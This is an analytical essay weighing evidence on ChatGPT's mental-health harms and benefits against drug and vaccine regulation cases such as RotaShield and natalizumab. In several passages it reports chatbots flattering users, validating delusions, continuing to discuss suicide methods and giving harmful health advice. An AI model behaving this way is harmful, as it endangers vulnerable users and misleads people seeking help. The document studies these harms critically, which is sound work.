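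To make these estimates, the company wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and looked for matches in real traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially as its methods improve.

Such rare cases are hard to detect, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of them. If the system wrongly flagged just 3 in every 10,000 users, those errors would make up more than 40 per cent of the psychosis and mania figure. The system also misses people, including anyone who never mentions their state of mind to the chatbot, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

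City AM's *ChatGPT* converted the 0.07 per cent into about 560,000 people a week, which implies 800 million weekly users. On the same basis, 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million people. Many of these people may need help, but the figures don't measure how many ChatGPT harmed. A crisis hotline would score close to 100 per cent on the suicide measure even if it helped its callers. OpenAI counted what people wrote, and didn't report what happened to them afterwards or how they would have fared without the chatbot. Some were probably ill before they used it, and some may have benefited from the conversation.

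The figures are still useful for planning because they show that conversations about suicide are a routine part of the product's use. That makes these conversations foreseeable in the sense that matters to courts and the CPSC.

### How many users would die by suicide anyway

More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year worldwide, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. In a world of about 8 billion, that is roughly 9 per 100,000. If the 900 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in February 2026 died by suicide at that rate, the number each year would be

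900,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 81,000,

or about 220 a day, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it raised the rate by 1 per cent, about 810 more people would die each year. If it lowered the rate by 1 per cent, about 810 fewer would.

The world rate is only a rough substitute, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and other ways. If their background rate were 8 or 10 per 100,000, the expected number would be 72,000 or 90,000. That uncertainty of 9,000 in either direction is 11 times as large as a 1 per cent effect.

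This is why the method used for vaccines is hard to apply here. Six cases were enough to raise concern about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because only about one was expected. Even several hundred extra suicides would go unnoticed among 81,000.

By the standard formula, a randomised trial would need about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise in suicide. For a 1 per cent rise, it would need about 1.75 billion in each group.

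Epidemiologists can also compare each patient with themselves at a different time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as sex or chronic illness. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* cites a British study that used this method and found that the risk of a clot in the brain's veins was 1.93 times as high in the 28 days after an AstraZeneca dose (95 per cent confidence interval 1.20 to 3.11).

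The same comparison could badly mislead if applied to chatbots. People may well talk to a chatbot more in the weeks when their mental health is getting worse, whereas they don't book a vaccination because a clot is forming. Heavy chatbot use would then come before a crisis whether or not it contributed.

### What individual cases can show

The lawsuits and news reports often quote the conversations, which the statistics leave out. A transcript may show a chatbot agreeing with a delusion, or continuing to discuss suicide methods after a user has announced a plan. Such transcripts are evidence about how the product could cause harm, and they may be enough to justify fixing a particular behaviour.

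Public cases don't show how often the harm happens. A case becomes public when a family finds the messages and goes to a lawyer or a journalist, and nobody knows what share of cases that is. With about 220 expected deaths a day among users, some people will have had disturbing conversations with ChatGPT shortly before they died even if it influenced none of them. Deaths that a chatbot prevented are even harder to find, because someone who feels better after a conversation has no reason to sue.

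*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed news coverage and found at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. It advises caution about claims of dependence on chatbots, because those claims come from journalists and families rather than clinical measurements.

Doctors' case reports are more reliable on the medical facts. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his conversations suggest that the chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. But his psychosis was drug-induced, so the chatbot can't have been the only cause.

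*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm from a survey. Delusions were present in 102, and the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports mentioned a death by suicide, and about a third mentioned earlier mental illness. We can't calculate a risk from these counts without knowing how many users the 185 reports represent.

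*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism that would fit many of these accounts. Human raters tend to reward agreeable answers during training, so a chatbot learns to agree. A user with a paranoid idea gets what sounds like independent confirmation and restates the idea more firmly, which makes the chatbot's next answer more paranoid. The researchers ran 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both user and chatbot, and found that paranoia in either role increased paranoia in the other. Since no humans took part, the simulations support only the chatbot's half of the mechanism.

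Researchers haven't agreed on what to count. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis", partly to avoid implying a cause that nobody has established. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses "AI delusions", a broader term that includes people who have a symptom but no diagnosis. A study that counts delusions will find more cases than one that counts psychotic illness, so their totals aren't comparable.

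Surveys at least let us calculate a rate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* summarises a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is alarming and hard to reconcile with OpenAI's much smaller ones, although the two sources cover different ages, products and periods. Some teenagers may have taken a clumsy reply as encouragement. We also can't tell from the answers how many of those who reported encouragement went on to hurt themselves.

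### Evidence from psychiatric records

Hospital records cover a defined group of patients and include clinicians' accounts written at the time. In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and by eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand symptoms or ease loneliness.

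The 38 cases are probably an undercount, because staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots. Some may also be wrongly attributed to chatbots, since nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, concedes that the study doesn't prove a direct causal link, but argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems a sensible basis for advising patients, but a much weaker one for estimating how many people a restriction would protect.

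The largest American study has similar strengths and weaknesses. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. Reviewers found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use worsening their psychosis, or 0.013 per cent of all the patients.

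Of those 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with only three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. The comparison can't rule out the reverse, that people whose psychosis is just beginning are more likely to have intense conversations with a chatbot.

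The reviewers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three who had previously been healthy. Most had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and 25 had already taken psychiatric medication. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the main danger is to people who are already ill or becoming ill, and a screening question about past treatment would identify many of them.

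Twenty-four of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery, in May 2024. The timing fits the idea that agreeable chatbots do more harm, but it could also be explained by more people using chatbots by then and more clinicians having heard of the problem.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 per cent converges with OpenAI's estimates, but the resemblance means little because the two measure different things. Their figure, from Vanderbilt, is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose clinicians attributed worsening psychosis to a chatbot in their notes. OpenAI's is the share of all users in a single week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. Multiplying 0.013 per cent by 900 million users would therefore not produce a meaningful number.

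### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

The best way to separate cause from coincidence is to change people's chatbot use and see what happens. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) found relatively little research of this kind. It notes that one 2025 trial compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that stopped using chatbots.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026) found that people who gave up AI became less lonely than a control group that didn't, and spent more time with others. The effect was stronger in people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they normally spent with AI each day. The heaviest users should have gained most from stopping if every hour with a chatbot added a little loneliness. Perhaps any harm comes from habits that build up over years, such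 as asking ChatGPT for advice instead of asking a friend.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in the other direction, which assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. It found no overall difference in loneliness or social health. The two results are compatible if three weeks is too short to form the habits that long-standing users have to break. A trial of this size could also easily miss a small effect.

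Observational studies tend to report worse results for chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which heavy use correlates with signs of emotional dependence. But this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

Loneliness is also not a severe harm, though it may contribute to one. None of these findings gives a rate for suicide or psychosis, and a trial of a few hundred people would be far too small to estimate either rate.

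### Health advice in four countries

Dangerous medical advice is easier to study, because an assessor can judge an answer without knowing what the user did next. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. These contained 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health.

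The researchers had another company's model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each answer from 1 to 7 for safety. They classed a conversation as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or below. In each country, between 20.6 and 26.3 per cent of the health conversations were high-risk. The median conversation scored 6. Conversations about general health information were seldom high-risk, but between a third and nearly a half of those about users' symptoms or existing conditions were. Common faults were incorrect or harmful advice and failure to send the person to a doctor.

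They then scored 5,657 of the conversations again, this time giving Gemini a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, since a diet or exercise plan that suits a healthy adult can injure someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that later models may refuse less and answer more. If so, some of the increase is a side effect of making the product more useful.

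One in five is the rate of hazardous conversations, not injuries. Because each conversation is scored by its worst answer, longer ones are more likely to fail. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, but no clinician checked the scores. The participants were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, so results may differ for other users. To estimate the rate of severe harm, researchers would need to know how many people followed the bad advice and how many of them became seriously ill because of it.

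### Putting a range on the estimate

Estimates based on only a few cases are uncertain even when the data are good. *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers*, a South African study of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, reports one clot in the brain's veins among women in their thirties. That was 2.8 times the expected number, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 15.4, so the result is compatible with a large increase in risk or none.

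The range of possible effects of ChatGPT on suicide has to run from a reduction to an increase. A decision-maker could test a 5 per cent reduction and a 5 per cent increase, which would mean about 4,050 fewer or 4,050 more deaths a year among 900 million users. No study supports those particular limits, but a decision-maker can use them to check whether a proposed restriction would still make sense if the true effect were at either one.

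The range should also cover different assumptions about who bears the risk. If 810 extra deaths a year were spread over all users, the added annual risk would be less than 1 in a million. If they all occurred among the 1.35 million users who, at OpenAI's rate, would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the added risk would be about 1 in 1,700. The true figure would be lower, because different people are in crisis in different weeks and the group is therefore larger over a year. It would still be far above the average, which would be a reason to prefer a safeguard aimed at those conversations over a restriction on everyone.

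OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could narrow the range by experiment. Most researchers could not run a trial with 18 million people in each group, but it would involve only 4 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. The company could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and compare them with those still waiting for it. However, OpenAI cannot tell whether someone who stops writing has died. To find out, it would need users' consent and the cooperation of the authorities that keep death records.

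## Estimating the benefits and the cost of blocking

A product's benefit is the difference between how its users fare with it and how they would fare without it, so the estimate depends as much on the alternatives as on the product. Patients would lose almost nothing if a company withdrew a painkiller and they all switched to an equally good one, but they would lose a great deal if no other painkiller existed.

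The benefit to the vulnerable group needs a separate estimate, because the people who bear most of the risk may gain more or less than other users. Clozapine, for example, endangers patients who have no other approved drug. If a chatbot disappeared, a student who used it for essays could ask a classmate for help, but someone who confided in it late at night might call a crisis line or might tell nobody.

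### The RotaShield vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants and young children. Before vaccines, it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. In August 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, an oral vaccine from Wyeth.

In trials, the rotavirus vaccine had prevented 70 to 90 per cent of severe cases of the disease. A few vaccinated infants had also developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the trials were too small to show whether the vaccine was the cause, so the label listed the condition as a possible side effect and officials arranged to monitor the national reporting system for cases.

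By 7 July 1999 the system had received 15 reports. The CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination, and Wyeth suspended distribution. After two large investigations, the CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, according to its *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. In October the CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation of RotaShield, and Wyeth took the vaccine off the market. *A benefit–risk analysis of rotavirus vaccination, France, 2015* notes that the American decision led to the vaccine's withdrawal worldwide.

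Rotavirus killed only 20 to 60 children a year in the United States, and *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the vaccine's withdrawal there prudent. Where the virus killed far more children, the same risk came with a much larger benefit. The rough comparison below assumes 4 million births a year in the United States and 130 million worldwide. It also assumes the vaccine would prevent 80 per cent of rotavirus deaths in the United States but only 50 per cent elsewhere, since oral vaccines often work less well in poor countries.

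| Per million infants vaccinated | United States | World average |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 5–15 | 2,700–4,600 |
| Deaths the vaccine would prevent | 4–12 | 1,350–2,300 |
| Extra bowel obstructions | 100–200 | 100–200 |

In the United States, the vaccine would have caused as many deaths as it prevented if between 2 and 12 per cent of the obstructions had been fatal, though it would also have kept many infants out of hospital. At the world average, it would have saved more than a thousand lives per million infants even if every obstruction had been fatal.

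There were still reasons to hesitate. Intussusception can kill an untreated infant, and hospitals were scarce in many of the places where rotavirus was deadliest. The table accounts for that, but it also applies the American risk everywhere, and nobody had checked whether the risk was the same in other countries. A health minister would also have had to persuade parents to accept a vaccine that American doctors no longer gave. If parents had lost trust in other vaccines as a result, the benefit would have been smaller.

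*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* argues that the failure to test and use RotaShield in poor countries may have led to millions of deaths over the following decade, which is probably too high. At the earlier death rate, there would have been between 3.5 and 5.9 million deaths in ten years. If the vaccine had reached half of all children and prevented half of the deaths among them, it would have saved roughly 0.9 to 1.5 million lives. Even that coverage may be optimistic, since *Childhood Intussusception* counted some 45 countries that had introduced the later vaccines, and most were middle- or high-income. But with lower coverage, the vaccine would still have saved a very large number of children.

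The next vaccines took another eight years of research, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*. The makers of RotaTeq and Rotarix each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 vaccinated infants with no cases. In practice it takes more, because some infants develop the condition even without the vaccine.

The trials ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that later studies in several high- and middle-income countries found a smaller risk, about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants, while an analysis of seven African countries found no significant increase after Rotarix. The delay did bring safer vaccines. They were probably worth the wait for American children, but almost certainly not for children in the countries with the most rotavirus deaths.

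### The two regulatory errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by blocking a good one, and the second error is much harder to see. When a baby needs surgery a week after a vaccination, the parents can connect the two events and a doctor can file a report. Nobody can identify the child who would have lived if RotaShield had stayed in use, because the records show only another death from diarrhoea. Officials also have more to fear from approving a harmful product, because a legislator can ask them about a named victim.

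The loss from blocking a product before release is even harder to see than the loss from withdrawing it later. Hundreds of millions of people would know what they had lost if a government switched off ChatGPT, but when a company quietly drops a feature that would have helped people in distress, they never hear of it.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, model a drug that either works or does nothing except cause side effects. They define c₁ as the harm to each patient from the side effects of an approved but useless drug, and c₂ as the harm to each patient from leaving the disease as it is when a good drug is rejected. They also count harm during the trial, when some participants may be taking a useless drug or everyone else may be waiting for a good one. They then choose the trial size and approval threshold that minimize the expected total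 harm.

Once the trial is over, its own costs no longer matter, and the rule becomes simple. If P is the probability that the drug works, given the results, the regulator should approve it when P × c₂ is greater than (1 − P) × c₁, which means when

P > c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data on deaths and disability to estimate the harm from a drug's side effects and from the disease it treats, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. Side effects scored 0.07 and pancreatic cancer 0.71. The regulator should therefore approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if it has more than a 9 per cent chance of working, since 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71) ≈ 0.09. Prostate cancer, which has better treatments, scored only 0.05, so a drug for it should need about a 58 per cent chance of working.

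Regulators usually express the threshold as the share of useless drugs that would pass the trial by luck. The conventional limit is 2.5 per cent for every disease. In the model, the best limit is 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By this measure, the FDA is too strict with drugs for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient with some others.

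The exact figures depend on assumptions that a regulator could reasonably reject. The model starts every drug at a 50 per cent chance of working and uses the same side-effect cost for all of them. It also does not account for a product like RotaShield, which worked well but severely harmed a few users. But the model supports the FDA's practice of accepting more risk when patients have no good alternative, because the severity scores already reflect existing treatments.

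The FDA has moved partway towards such methods. It issued guidance on Bayesian statistics for device trials in 2010 and has now done the same for drugs, as Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports. Bayesian statistics let a company combine its trial results with earlier evidence. Setting the threshold by the severity of the disease would be a further step.

### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

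For chatbots, the best evidence of benefit comes from products designed for mental health. The best known is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) describes a trial that assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to Therabot for four weeks or to a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent and eating-disorder concerns by 19 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

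Those percentages overstate the chatbot's effect, because people on waiting lists often improve too. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot's inappropriate responses, such as medical advice, 13 times. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by staff, and ChatGPT's users don't have that supervision.

A larger trial randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to an AI platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had modestly better anxiety scores than both other groups. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that their depression scores improved more than the waiting list's but not more than the therapy group's. The students rated their own symptoms. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of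 anxiety and depression* reports that Kai combines conversation with exercises and journaling, and passes users to a human when their safety is in doubt.

Results across products are mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants, and found an average effect of d = −0.40. (d is the difference between groups divided by the spread of scores, and 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect.) In eight studies of anxiety, with 1,161 participants, the effect was close to zero. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that Flourish, a well-being app, made students feel happier and less lonely but had no effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

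Some studies have no comparison group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed users of a chatbot called Ash over their first four weeks. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved in those weeks anyway.

### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

Two trials in 2026 compared ChatGPT with a therapy chatbot and with no intervention. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) studied 147 adults for three weeks. Compared with no intervention, ChatGPT and the therapy app ChatMind lowered scores on a standard depression questionnaire by almost the same amount (d = −0.44 and −0.47). Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The researchers recruited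 partly through an app with the same parent company as ChatMind, and they excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

The second trial, *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), included 501 Mandarin speakers with at least mild symptoms. After 28 days, users of the counselling chatbot Nancy scored 2.13 points better than ChatGPT users on the same 27-point questionnaire, and 2.95 points better than people on a waiting list. ChatGPT users therefore did only about 0.8 points better than people on the waiting list. But people who received a self-help e-book did nearly three points worse than those who received nothing. The book is unlikely to have been so harmful, so something else may have affected the scores.

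Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran larger trials and found less benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about hobbies. About 75 per cent of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice. After two to three weeks, their well-being was no better than that of the control group. In every group, about 6 to 8 per cent had become noticeably more depressed or anxious.

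This result suggests that following a chatbot's advice and feeling better afterward is poor evidence that the advice helped, because people who followed tips about their hobbies reported the same improvement. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is useless, since both groups used a chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They created versions of an open model, Llama 3.1, that varied in friendliness, and 2,028 people each talked to one every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions were more engaging and likeable, and left people in a better mood straight after a conversation. They brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health over the month, yet people were sadder when the month of conversations ended. Those who talked about their feelings finished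 in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics.

User satisfaction is therefore a bad measure of benefit here. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and a company that measured success by return visits would have counted these participants as successes.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other large trial, which, as mentioned earlier, had no group without a chatbot. The trial assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. These assignments made no significant difference to loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer were lonelier and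 more dependent on it, though here too loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI, and the company therefore helped decide what to measure in a trial of its own product, though this doesn't invalidate the result.

None of these trials can show whether a general-purpose chatbot helps people in a suicidal or psychotic crisis. For ethical reasons, Luettgau and colleagues limited their trial to one conversation per participant and recruited ordinary members of the public. They also filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them. The trials suggest a small benefit or none for most users, but the effect on vulnerable users is unknown and could be harmful.

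### What people in distress would use instead

If a chatbot were blocked, few people in distress would go straight to a therapist instead. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to the researcher Nicholas Jacobson in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23 per cent of people with depression in high-income countries get even minimally adequate treatment, and 8 per cent in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Waits for mental health services average more than three months. Many people also don't think they need treatment, or would rather manage on their own.

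Purpose-built chatbots are not an obvious replacement either. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, points out that these conversations happen on chatbots people already use for everyday tasks, rather than on a product they chose for mental health. People also use self-guided mental health tools much less in ordinary life than in trials, so Therabot's results might not hold after a general release.

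The effect of losing a chatbot depends on what its users would get instead. Suppose a chatbot leaves a distressed user 1 point better off on a depression scale than no support would, and treatment by a clinician leaves them 4 points better off. (The numbers are invented, though the first is close to the 0.8 points cited above.) If the chatbot is no longer available, each user who gets treatment instead gains 3 points, and each user who gets nothing loses 1.

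With 100 such users, if 10 get treatment and 90 get nothing, the group loses 90 − 30 = 60 points. If 30 get treatment, it gains 90 − 70 = 20 points. The gains and losses balance when 25 of the 100 get treatment.

The calculation depends on how many people would start treatment because the chatbot had gone. With so few clinicians and such long waits, that number is probably well below 25 in 100. The 23 per cent who already receive adequate care are close to that figure, but this calculation does not count them.

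Friends and family may be a more realistic alternative. The earlier finding that people who gave up AI spent more time with others suggests chatbots had replaced some human company. But someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family may not turn to them.

If OpenAI alone blocked conversations about distress, many users would take them to another chatbot, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. Switching could take only minutes, so the block would deprive those users of little, but it would also protect few of them. A regulator could close off most of the alternatives at once, so it would need much better evidence about what people in distress would do next.

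## Weighing benefits to many against severe harm to a few

To weigh benefits against harms, a decision-maker has to measure both on the same scale. One option is to count healthy years, meaning years of life in full health, which health economists call quality-adjusted life years. The simplest rule then needs four numbers:

- b, the average benefit per user, in healthy years
- r, the added risk of the severe harm for each user over the same period
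- h, the number of healthy years that each case of harm costs
- w, any extra weight for harm to the people who end up worst off, where w = 1 means no extra weight

The net benefit per user is b − rwh. The product breaks even when this equals zero, which happens when

r = b/(wh).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives its average user 0.001 healthy years (about nine hours) over a year of use, and the harm is a death that takes away 40 healthy years. The break-even risk is 0.001/40, or 1 in 40,000 a year, if w = 1, and 1 in 400,000 a year if w = 10.

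If the chatbot has 900 million users, a risk of 1 in 40,000 means 22,500 deaths a year. Users gain 900,000 healthy years in total and lose the same number. Under this rule, nine extra healthy hours for each user would therefore make up for 22,500 deaths. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to explain what is wrong with adding up gains and losses across people in this way, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

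As in the earlier examples, the average also doesn't show who bears the risk. If all the deaths occur among the 0.15 per cent of users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, each of them has a 1 in 60 chance of dying. On average they lose eight months of healthy life and gain nine hours, even though the net benefit across all users is zero.

The calculation therefore requires separate values of b and r for each group. At a risk of 1 in 60, the chatbot's benefit to the vulnerable group would equal its harm only if it gave each member eight months of healthy life. In practice, it would have to prevent about as many deaths in that group as it caused.

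### Natalizumab

The FDA approved natalizumab before anyone knew how much its main danger varied between patients. The drug (brand name Tysabri) treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. It works by keeping certain immune cells out of the brain, which may also weaken the brain's defences against the JC virus. Between 50 and 90 per cent of adults carry this virus without symptoms, according to Glenn, Berger and McEntire's *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2025). In some patients it causes progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables them.

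The FDA approved natalizumab on 23 November 2004, after trials with about 4,000 patients. According to Jones and Katz's *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, an account from the FDA's neurology division, only about 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more by then, and none of the trial patients was known to have PML. By the rule of three, 1,100 patients without a case could rule out only a risk above about 2.7 per 1,000. The average risk later proved slightly lower.

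The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported the first cases within weeks. Two patients in a long-term trial had developed PML after taking natalizumab with another drug, interferon beta-1a, for more than two years, and one of them had died. A patient taking natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, also died. Biogen Idec withdrew the drug in February 2005, and the FDA halted the trials.

The company then re-examined the trial patients and found no further cases. In March 2006 the FDA asked a panel of 12 advisers whether natalizumab should return to the market. FDA staff had written that it was unclear which patients would find the drug's balance of risks and benefits acceptable. All 12 advisers voted to bring it back, but five opposed letting doctors use it as a first treatment, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA advisory panel recommends approval of Tysabri*.

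The FDA allowed natalizumab back on sale in June 2006, mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed, under a restricted programme that registered every patient. The agency wrote in *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, "No one can predict who will get PML." Doctors suspected that other immune-suppressing drugs raised the risk, but they could not usefully estimate any one patient's risk.

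Jones and Katz report that the register's nearly complete follow-up let researchers identify more than two years of treatment and earlier use of immunosuppressants as risk factors. Antibodies to the JC virus, which show that a person has been infected, were a third. In January 2012 the FDA cleared a blood test for them.

*Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2012) reported 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. Researchers had blood samples taken before diagnosis for 54 of those patients, and all 54 were positive for the antibodies. The table combines the study's figures for all patients and for antibody-negative patients with the estimates the FDA (2012) added to the drug's label.

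| Patients | PML cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All patients | 2.1 |
| Antibody-negative | 0.09 or fewer |
| Antibody-positive, no earlier immunosuppressants, months 1–24 | Fewer than 1 |
| Antibody-positive, no earlier immunosuppressants, months 25–48 | 4 |
| Antibody-positive, earlier immunosuppressants, months 1–24 | 2 |
| Antibody-positive, earlier immunosuppressants, months 25–48 | 11 |

The highest risk was more than 100 times the lowest, so the average of 2.1 was a poor estimate of most patients' risk. The neurologist Robert Fox told Practical Neurology (2012) that "natalizumab is a different drug for different patients".

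A negative test does not rule out PML. The FDA gave a false negative rate of 3 per cent, and a patient can catch the virus later. Glenn and colleagues cite a study in which 10.9 per cent of patients who first tested negative became positive during treatment, so doctors should repeat the test about every six months. They also describe a newer test that agreed with the original in only 85.5 per cent of cases and tended to put patients in higher risk groups.

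It is less clear how many cases the test has prevented. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Incidence and Risk Stratification Among Natalizumab Users in France* (2020) found that the rate of PML rose by 45.3 per cent a year before 2013, when France introduced recommendations on reducing the risk, and then fell by 23.0 per cent a year until 2016. The researchers suggest that antibody testing may explain the fall. In the United States, the rate rose until 2015 and then stayed level until 2023, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024). But in *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason* (2017), Krämer, Tenberge and colleagues wrote that cases were not becoming rarer despite testing. A test can only help if doctors and patients act on the result, and some high-risk patients may choose to stay on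 a drug that works for them.

The case for taking that risk has weakened since 2012. Glenn and colleagues report that ocrelizumab, a newer drug, is about as effective as natalizumab and has a far lower risk of PML. For a high-risk patient who could take either drug, the only benefit to weigh against natalizumab's added risk is now any benefit it offers beyond ocrelizumab's, and there may be none.

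### The net benefit of natalizumab

*Quantifying the Risks and Benefits of Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (Dorsey, Thompson and colleagues, 2007) calculated the drug's net benefit in healthy years. Over the first two years of treatment, patients gained 0.033 healthy years, or 12 days, from fewer relapses and less disability, and lost 0.001 healthy years to PML.

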